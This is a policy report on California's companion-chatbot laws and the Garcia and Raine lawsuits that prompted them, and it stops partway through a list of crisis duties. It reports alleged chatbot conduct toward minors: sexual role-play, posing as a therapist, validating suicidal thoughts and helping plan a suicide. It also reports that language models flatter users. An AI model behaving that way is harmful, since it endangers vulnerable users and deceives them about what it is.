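# State laws on companion chatbots after the Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits

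## The lawsuits and the parents who campaigned for new laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI openly sell this relationship. Their users pick or build a character and treat it as a friend, mentor, therapist or romantic partner. General-purpose assistants can fit the description too. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, includes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini because such systems often write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. It also cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general, according to which roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, with 11% using one daily.

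Since 2025, several US states have passed laws that place duties on operators of companion chatbots, meaning the people or companies that make the chatbots available to users in a state. By then, parents had begun to sue, alleging that chatbots had drawn their children into long, intimate exchanges and then failed to help them, or encouraged them, when the children wrote about suicide. Two of these cases shaped the debate over the laws more than any others, and neither has produced a verdict.

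### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Orlando. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

According to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, chatbots on the platform engaged her son in sexual role-play and presented themselves as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, no chatbot told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help. She also said that on his last night, the character he was closest to urged him to "come home" to her. Some of these messages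 are public, and they are a little less one-sided than the summaries of them. In an exchange reprinted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in *Companion chatbots* (2025), the character responded to talk of suicide by telling him not to hurt himself, but it did so in role, as a lover who could not bear to lose him.

Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists Garcia's legal claims, which include strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and violations of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. Strict product liability is the most ambitious. Under it, the maker of a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes, and the injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The claim can succeed only if a chatbot is a product. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products,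 and the First Amendment protects them.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of it proceed. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether they would add up to a legal claim, so the ruling established nothing about why Sewell died. The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), went through the decision claim by claim:

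- On speech, the defendants relied on the right of users to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway allowed them to invoke that right on their users' behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".
- On product liability, she treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.
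- On Google, she accepted two theories. Google might be liable as the maker of a component part, since the underlying model originated there, and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies.
- She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Goldman thought the ruling was badly wrong. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is whose speech they are. He also called the line between a defect in the app and the app's content illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app produces. FIRE, a group that litigates for free speech, complained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge had given the First Amendment only a cursory look. Goldman's objection about content has some force. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but Garcia's complaint is mainly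 about what the characters wrote to her son, and Conway's distinction does not make clear whether that counts as design or content.

Character.AI settled several suits in January 2026, including Garcia's, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). A settlement contains no finding of fault. The speech ruling was never tested at trial, so it remains one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts don't have to follow.

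### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), by the Tech Justice Law Project, summarizes their allegations. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it over several months. The family alleges that the version he used, GPT-4o, validated his darkest thoughts and eventually helped him plan his death. They also say OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market over the objections of its safety staff.

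The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists the claims as wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. In the design claim, the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. They also allege that OpenAI already had a safer design, because it could block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

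OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. The family's side says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Both counts could be right, in which case a jury would have to decide whether the repeated referrals to help outweigh everything else in the same conversations.

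That jury trial is some way off. Other plaintiffs, represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the California courts to bring the suits against OpenAI together before one judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, although the Tech Justice Law Project had helped to file their case. The San Francisco Superior Court granted it on February 3, 2026. Its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The first issue in dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service, to which the strict rule would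 not apply.

In September 2026, an NPR review of court records found at least 75 suits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) listed 13 more complaints, all filed against OpenAI over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

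### Why the parents wanted statutes as well

To win redress for their son's death, the Raines must persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the death. OpenAI contests each of these claims. A statute can impose duties before anyone is harmed. For example, legislators can require every operator to maintain a crisis protocol, a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm that includes referral to a crisis line. An operator without one would be in breach even if no one had been harmed, whether or not a chatbot counts as a product.

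Legislators can leave enforcement to public prosecutors, or they can add a private right of action, which lets people sue under the law themselves. They can also provide for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that a successful plaintiff recovers without proving a loss of that size. California's SB 243, the first of these bills, has both. A person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) described the damages as "up to" $1,000, although $1,000 is the minimum. The fixed sum hardly matters to a bereaved family, whose actual damages would be far higher, but it matters more to someone with a real injury that is hard to value in money.

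A plaintiff using SB 243's private right of action must still show an injury that resulted from the violation, which is the hardest part of a case like Raine. The bill's drafters did not intend this right to replace the older kinds of suit, since the bill's duties add to those in other laws.

Garcia first asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law, under which she was suing. She also asked for a ban on romantic or sensual output to children, and for mandatory safety testing, crisis protocols and age assurance, meaning any method of establishing whether a user is a child. Her lawsuit led her to ask Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data. She said Character Technologies had claimed her son's last messages as trade secrets, and that although her lawyers had reviewed them, she had not been allowed to read them herself. Finally, she asked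 Congress to rule out the First Amendment as a defense for child exploitation through AI and to keep investigating the industry.

### The campaign

State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, three months after Garcia sued. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 8. In a statement included in the committee's analysis, Padilla cited the death of "a teenager in Florida" as the event that made the danger evident. The committee's staff also quoted at length from press reports of Garcia's suit and a Texas family's suit against Character.AI. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the bill.

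On July 8, 2025, Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento and testified before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Transparency Coalition published her testimony in *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). She told members that the chatbot had never referred her son to a crisis line, and that app stores had listed Character.AI as suitable for children 12 and over. She said he might still be alive if a law like SB 243, with its suicide protocols, had been in place. Padilla's office wrote in *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* that she testified for the bill at multiple hearings.

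Nobody can test whether a crisis protocol would have helped Sewell Setzer, but OpenAI claims in its Raine defense that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If that is true, a duty to refer users to a crisis line would not have been enough in his case, and a law meant to prevent such deaths would have to cover the rest of the conversation.

Garcia then testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on September 16, 2025, and the Raines testified to the same subcommittee that month. The Raines' law firm, Edelson PC, credits their testimony with helping to bring about two federal bills, the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act.

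In April 2026 Maria Raine campaigned in Sacramento, as Garcia had before her. She joined a press conference for SB 1119 and AB 2023, two parallel bills on children's use of chatbots, and testified for them at a hearing. *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, the press release from Padilla's office announcing this, presents the allegations in the Raines' complaint as fact, but no court has found that ChatGPT coached Adam to end his life. SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. In *A Victory for Children*, the lawmakers' joint release on its passage, the Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

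Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died by suicide in Colorado in November 2023, months before Sewell Setzer's death. Montoya told NPR that Character.AI's chatbots had started sexual conversations that Juliana had not sought, and that police had found the exchanges on her phone. The family sued and was among those that settled in January 2026. Montoya also approached lawmakers in her home state, hoping to help design a law to make chatbots safer for minors.

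A few organizations were behind most of the lawsuits and campaigning. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought Garcia's case. Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the Raines' case, with technical advice from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. The Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for AI regulation, campaigned for SB 243, and its chief executive stood beside Garcia at the July press conference. Edelson PC says it has also advised Governor Gavin Newsom, the state attorney general's office and state senators on chatbot bills. The firm represents dozens of families against AI companies and has an interest in laws that let families sue, so it was not a neutral adviser, though its advice was not necessarily bad.

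### How much the cases changed

SB 243's author named the death of Garcia's son, Sewell, as a reason for the bill, and the committee relied on press accounts that drew on Garcia's court filing. Without the suit, much of Sewell's conversations with the chatbot would probably have stayed private.

The Raine case may have influenced SB 243 less than people sometimes assume. Padilla introduced the bill more than two months before Adam died and almost seven months before his parents sued. By late August, the Senate had already passed it 28 to 5. The case may have affected the last stage. Padilla wrote to every member of the Legislature that month, after learning of Adam's death, and in September the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and a final Senate vote 33 to 3. The Raine case may have helped widen the margin, but legislators had also weakened the bill by dropping its requirement for outside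 audits, which would have won votes on its own. The case clearly influenced Adam's Law.

There is no direct evidence that the Garcia case prompted New York's 2025 companion law. The timing gives reason to suspect a connection but falls well short of showing one. New York was one of several states with companion chatbot bills that year, as Pluribus News noted in *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*, and news of the Florida suit had by then spread across the country.

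The companies also changed their products. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later it announced parental controls that would let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notice when the system detected acute distress. SB 243 had not yet passed and does not require such controls, so the lawsuit and the publicity around it more likely prompted them.

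Character.AI's motives are harder to determine. In late October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters. By then Garcia's suit was a year old and had survived the motion to dismiss, more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into seven companies' chatbots, and Newsom had signed SB 243 earlier that month. Any of these could have prompted the decision. But SB 243 still lets minors use companion chatbots, with reminders and limits on sexual content, and Newsom had just vetoed AB 1064, which came closer to a ban. Character.AI therefore went further than the law required, which suggests that it was responding to the lawsuits or the fear of more. The Assembly committee's staff likewise attributed the industry's changes to lawsuits and growing concern about children. Their list of companies that made changes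 also includes Meta, which announced parental controls for its chatbots that October, and Snap, which gave parents a way to restrict its My AI.

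## Safety duties or a ban: California's two bills of 2025

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two bills to protect children from harm by companion chatbots. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, lets children use the chatbots but regulates how operators run them. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have kept the chatbots away from children until operators made them safe. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Governor Gavin Newsom would sign both. On October 13 he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

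### SB 243 as signed

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do and not on how a company markets it, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It excludes three kinds of product:

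- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that can talk only about the game
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers, if they do not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Most of the duties protect users of any age. Operators must give clear notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. They may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without maintaining a crisis protocol. The protocol must keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. Operators must publish the protocol's details on their websites and warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

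When the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must do three more things. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must by default remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last duty is narrow and may not cover written sexual role-play, which involves no images and may never include a direct instruction. Megan Garcia says chatbots engaged in such role-play with her son. Padilla returned to the duty in a later bill, SB 300. In 2026 legislators voted to repeal the duties toward minors and replace them with Adam's Law.

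The word "knows" is open to interpretation. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* advises clients that the word covers a company that "reasonably should be aware" of a user's age. That is prudent advice, but the statute doesn't include that standard. Critics of the bill read the word as requiring actual knowledge, which would let an operator avoid the duties by not asking users their age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* suggests that the answer may depend on what information an operator collects and on AB 1043, a separate California law on age assurance.

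From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", which the law does not define. An injured person can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law gives no enforcement role to the attorney general or any other public body.

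### What the amendments removed

The bill was much stricter in July 2025, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard it. That version required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. At the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, operators would have had to notify adults as well as children that the chatbot was not human. They would also have had to undergo independent compliance audits and publish summaries of the results.

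The July version of SB 243 would also have required operators to report how many times users expressed suicidal thoughts and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law requires them to report only the number of referrals they issued. An operator whose chatbot often raised the subject but never referred anyone to help would therefore report zero. The Raine family's side emphasizes how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide, but SB 243 does not require any operator to report that figure.

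Amendments on September 4 eliminated the audits, added exemptions and delayed the reports. Legislators also dropped the ban on unpredictable rewards. According to the Senate's floor analysis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed that ban on constitutional grounds. It argued that the ban restricted speech, so the state would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. It made a similar argument against the crisis protocol, which legislators kept.

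Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, had endorsed SB 243 in February partly because it restricted engagement tactics. Days before the final vote, the group withdrew its support, as did Tech Oversight California and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. In its letter to Padilla, *SB 243* (Haworth, 2025), Tech Oversight California objected to the weaker notices, the "actual knowledge" standard, the exemptions for games and smart speakers, the loss of audits, and the wait until 2027 for reports. According to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the pediatricians warned that parents might wrongly believe the law protected their children.

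These groups were right that the bill had become much weaker. Their claim that it could do harm is less convincing. Haworth feared it might limit people's ways to seek redress, but SB 243 leaves every other legal duty and remedy in place. It would leave children worse off only if parents became less watchful because of it, or if legislators in California or elsewhere treated it as enough.

Padilla's defense to Lima-Strong was that he wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Two people briefed on the talks said Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to see the bill more favorably as an alternative to AB 1064. A third group, TechNet, still had concerns about both bills.

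### AB 1064 and the "foreseeably capable" test

AB 1064 also began as a much broader bill. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) covered AI systems that gave children social scores, assessed their emotions or collected their biometric data, and it limited the use of children's personal information to train AI. One of its tests for chatbots was whether a product could foreseeably cause a child to develop a harmful emotional attachment. Legislators removed all of this before the final votes, which the bill's supporters attributed partly to the state's budget problems.

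The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), had one central rule. An operator could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thinking, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
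- offering therapy without direct supervision by a licensed professional, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement in a way that overrode the safeguards against the other behaviors.

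Its definition of a companion chatbot was narrower than SB 243's. The system had to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

Until January 1, 2027, the rule would have applied only if the operator actually knew that the user was a child. After that date, an operator would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages, but unlike SB 243, the bill set no minimum for damages.

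### The arguments before the veto

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and Attorney General Rob Bonta backed it. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the bill's supporters argued that the harms to children came from companies' choice to simulate intimacy and exploit children's need for attachment. A break reminder does not change that design, but AB 1064 would have required companies to address it before children could use the product. Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill targeted erotica and addictive engagement and would have left educational tools available (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

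The industry coalition mainly objected that the bill would reach far beyond companion apps. Its members argued in the legislative debate that nobody could say objectively when a reply encourages disordered eating, since healthy-eating advice that helps one user might harm another with an undisclosed disorder. They also attacked the clause on validation and accuracy, asking whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus. The Santa Claus example is weaker than the eating one, because the clause was about putting a user's beliefs first, and a court could easily distinguish a kind answer to a small child from flattery of a dangerous belief.

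The coalition added a constitutional argument in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). The Supreme Court had struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the coalition thought a ban on chatbots would fail for the same reason, especially for 16- and 17-year-olds. This was a serious risk for the bill, although no court had settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

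Other parts of the letter are weak. The coalition criticized language about products "intended to be used" by children, but legislators had already removed that language. It also warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. It reached those figures by assuming that California would miss out on all of the main economic gains from AI, which a bill about children's companion chatbots is very unlikely to cause.

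Both sides lobbied, but industry groups reported spending more. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying, CCIA $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors, $40,000. Common Sense Media reported just over $94,000. These sums covered many bills. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on political ads, including over two dozen warning that AB 1064 would hurt classrooms. After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The disclosed figures fall well short of that, but they exclude the summer, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

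In his veto message, Newsom made much the same objection as the coalition. He called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely and could not do so without access to it. He promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. Bauer-Kahan said Newsom had sided with "Big Tech" over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

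### Would AB 1064 have been a ban?

The bill probably would not have banned minors from using chatbots in general. It covered only products with all three features in its definition, so an operator could have offered minors a version that didn't remember earlier conversations or never asked unprompted emotional questions. A math tutor that remembered a student's mistakes would not have been covered. CCIA objected that the bill did not define "emotion-based", and that even a bot asking whether a user needed anything might qualify. A court would be unlikely to read the bill that broadly, because the bot also had to simulate a human-like relationship. CCIA's better example was a bot that prompts a child to write about their feelings, which mental health professionals often recommend. If that bot also remembered and discussed earlier conversations, the bill might well have covered it.

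Chatbots that met the definition faced a very demanding standard. A language model composes each reply afresh, so nobody can test every conversation it might have. Developers can make harmful replies rarer but can't guarantee that none will occur. Under AB 1064, the test was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of, with no exception for an operator that had taken reasonable precautions. The bill's preamble included a finding that safety measures work less well in long conversations, which a plaintiff could have quoted against almost any operator. The validation clause would have been especially difficult to meet because language models are known to flatter users. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that year for this reason.

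A court might have read "foreseeably" to mean likely in ordinary use, and an operator with strong filters and good test results might then have met the standard. But the bill did not define the word, and a company relying on that reading would have risked $25,000 per violation, plus punitive damages, if a judge disagreed. No operator of a general language model could have been confident of complying while keeping companion features on for minors.

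So Newsom was largely right about companion chatbots and overstated the danger to everything else, although cautious companies might have withdrawn more than the bill required. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025), had itself said in a press release that an earlier version "would ban AI companions for minors". Such a ban could do harm as well as good. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study is weak evidence about children, because its participants were adults reporting on themselves.

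### One conversation under both bills

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for four hours and, two hours in, mentions suicide. The operator knows her age, and the chatbot meets both definitions. This is what each bill would have required:

| Time | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | The operator must have a published crisis protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. | The operator must not offer her the chatbot if it is foreseeably capable of any listed behavior. |
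| At the start | The operator must tell her that she is talking to AI. | No separate duty. |
| When she mentions suicide | The operator must refer her to a crisis service and follow its protocol for preventing suicide content. | No duty to refer her. If the chatbot encourages self-harm or discourages her from seeking help, that is strong evidence of a violation. |
| After three hours | The operator must remind her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. | No duty. |
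| After four hours | Nothing more. The next reminder is due at six hours. | No duty. |
| Afterward | The referral counts toward the annual report. She can sue if a violation injured her. | The attorney general can sue for a violation even if she was unharmed. She or a parent can sue if she suffered actual harm. |

Neither bill would have required the operator to end the conversation or alert a parent. If the operator did not know her age, SB 243 would still require the crisis referral but not the reminder. In that case, AB 1064 would have protected her only from 2027 on, and not if the operator had reasonably determined that she was an adult.

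Suppose she has 40 such conversations and the operator sends no reminder in any of them. SB 243 does not make clear whether each missed reminder is a separate violation. The minimum damages would be $40,000 if a court counted $1,000 for each missed reminder, or $1,000 if it treated the whole failure as one violation. Either way, she would first have to show that the missing reminders injured her.

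### SB 243 in force

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. It is difficult to judge how well operators are complying. They must publish their crisis protocols, but the law no longer requires an auditor to check them, and the first annual reports are not due until July 2027. It is also unclear whether anyone has recovered damages under the law. Compliance may also reduce users' privacy, since to detect suicidal thoughts an operator may need to monitor and analyze conversations, and perhaps keep sensitive records.

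In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University published an opinion paper arguing that reminders that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective or even harmful. They cite studies, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, in which people became attached to chatbots even though they knew what they were talking to. Some users confide in a chatbot because they think it will not judge them as a person might, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. Reminding isolated users that their only source of support is not a person could make them lonelier and, the researchers warn, might in extreme cases contribute to suicidal thoughts.

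That warning is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and some experimental evidence suggests that labels do matter, at least early on. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI was better than humans at creating closeness only when people believed it was human. But they studied first encounters. Someone who has talked to the same character for months is in a different position, because they already know what the label says.

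The content of a notice may also matter. SB 243 requires only that teenagers learn the chatbot is artificial. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Disclosing that intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment concerned policy persuasion rather than companionship, but its result suggests testing a notice that tells teenagers when a chatbot is designed to keep them talking.

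Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections apply mainly to one part of SB 243's reminder, the statement that the chatbot is not human. They give no reason to drop the suggestion to take a break. They also want researchers to find out when reminders should pause. SB 243 has no provision for pausing them, so a reminder could come due while a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts.

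## Meeting California's 2026 rules for child users, known as Adam's Law

When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised another bill in 2026. That bill's framework came from a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which OpenAI and AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed early that year. The measure would have put rules on age assurance, risk assessment, content, privacy and audits directly to voters. Child safety advocates and technology policy groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI's part in writing it. One of them, Children Now, complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the later bill. Business groups also preferred legislation to a ballot measure. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, told senators that the legislature was where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table".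 Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold.

Legislators built on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The three became joint authors of SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. On Friday, August 28, they amended it, partly to narrow the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI (2026) sent Governor Newsom a letter of support dated the same day and announced its support on August 31, shortly before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cited a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach Newsom the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026.

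### Determining who is a child

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. It adds exemptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and for employers that offer one only to their staff.

Under SB 243, an operator owed special duties to children only if it knew they were children. The final text of Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators choose between determining each user's age and treating everyone as a child. An operator that determines ages may also bar children altogether. It must then publish a description of how it checks ages, but it is exempt from almost all the other new duties.

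*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, explains that operators of apps will mostly rely on a signal from the user's device to check age. A separate law, AB 1043, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. The system then tells each app which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app developer must request the signal when a user downloads and opens the app, and the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

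A chatbot on a website may receive no such signal. The operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft regulations would let operators estimate age from a user's face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Operators could not rely on users' own statements about their age.

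An operator could avoid these checks by treating everyone as a child, but it then could not lift the time limits or turn on memory for any user until it actually knew that the user was an adult. Few operators of general-purpose assistants are likely to accept that.

### Assessing and mitigating covered harms

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a written risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of each covered harm, meaning any of the following that a child's use of the chatbot causes:

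- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and name or describe any outside experts who helped it develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that decision. It may cover several comparable chatbots in one assessment, or reuse an assessment made under another law if the scope is similar.

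Under Adam's Law, the operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found, and it can release the chatbot once it has done so. This is the main difference from AB 1064, which would have kept a chatbot with foreseeable harms away from children altogether.

The duty to assess a chatbot begins with its release or a substantial modification, so one already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until it is next substantially modified. This probably matters little for large developers, which update their models often, but an old companion app that nobody maintains could go unassessed for years.

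### Default settings and prohibited behavior

Operators must set four defaults for children, which only a parent with a linked account can change:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If no parent links an account, the defaults stay in place. The law sets no minimum length for the break between a child's sessions, and the daily limit does not prevent a child from switching to another company's chatbot.

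The rule on memory is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to stored conversations as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The operator may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening over time.

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI had pressed for memory, arguing that it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, notice worrying patterns and support learning. The safety argument is weaker than it looks, because the law's definition of memory already excludes information needed to keep a child safe. An operator can retain a warning sign from last week's conversation without keeping everything else the child said. The learning argument is better, since a tutor that forgets a student's mistakes is less useful.

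Operators must also take reasonable measures to ensure that a chatbot does not encourage a child toward self-harm, drinking, drug use or disordered eating, or discourage the child from raising health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult. They must take the same measures against a chatbot trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. The chatbot also may not express or simulate romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, flatter excessively, discourage breaks, or claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion.

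The ban on simulated romance clearly covers written romantic role-play, which could fall outside SB 243's narrower rule on sexual content. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, a single bad reply would not by itself prove a violation.

### Responding to a crisis

An operator that admits children needs a documented crisis protocol that includes a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must take at least one of two further actions:

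- notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so
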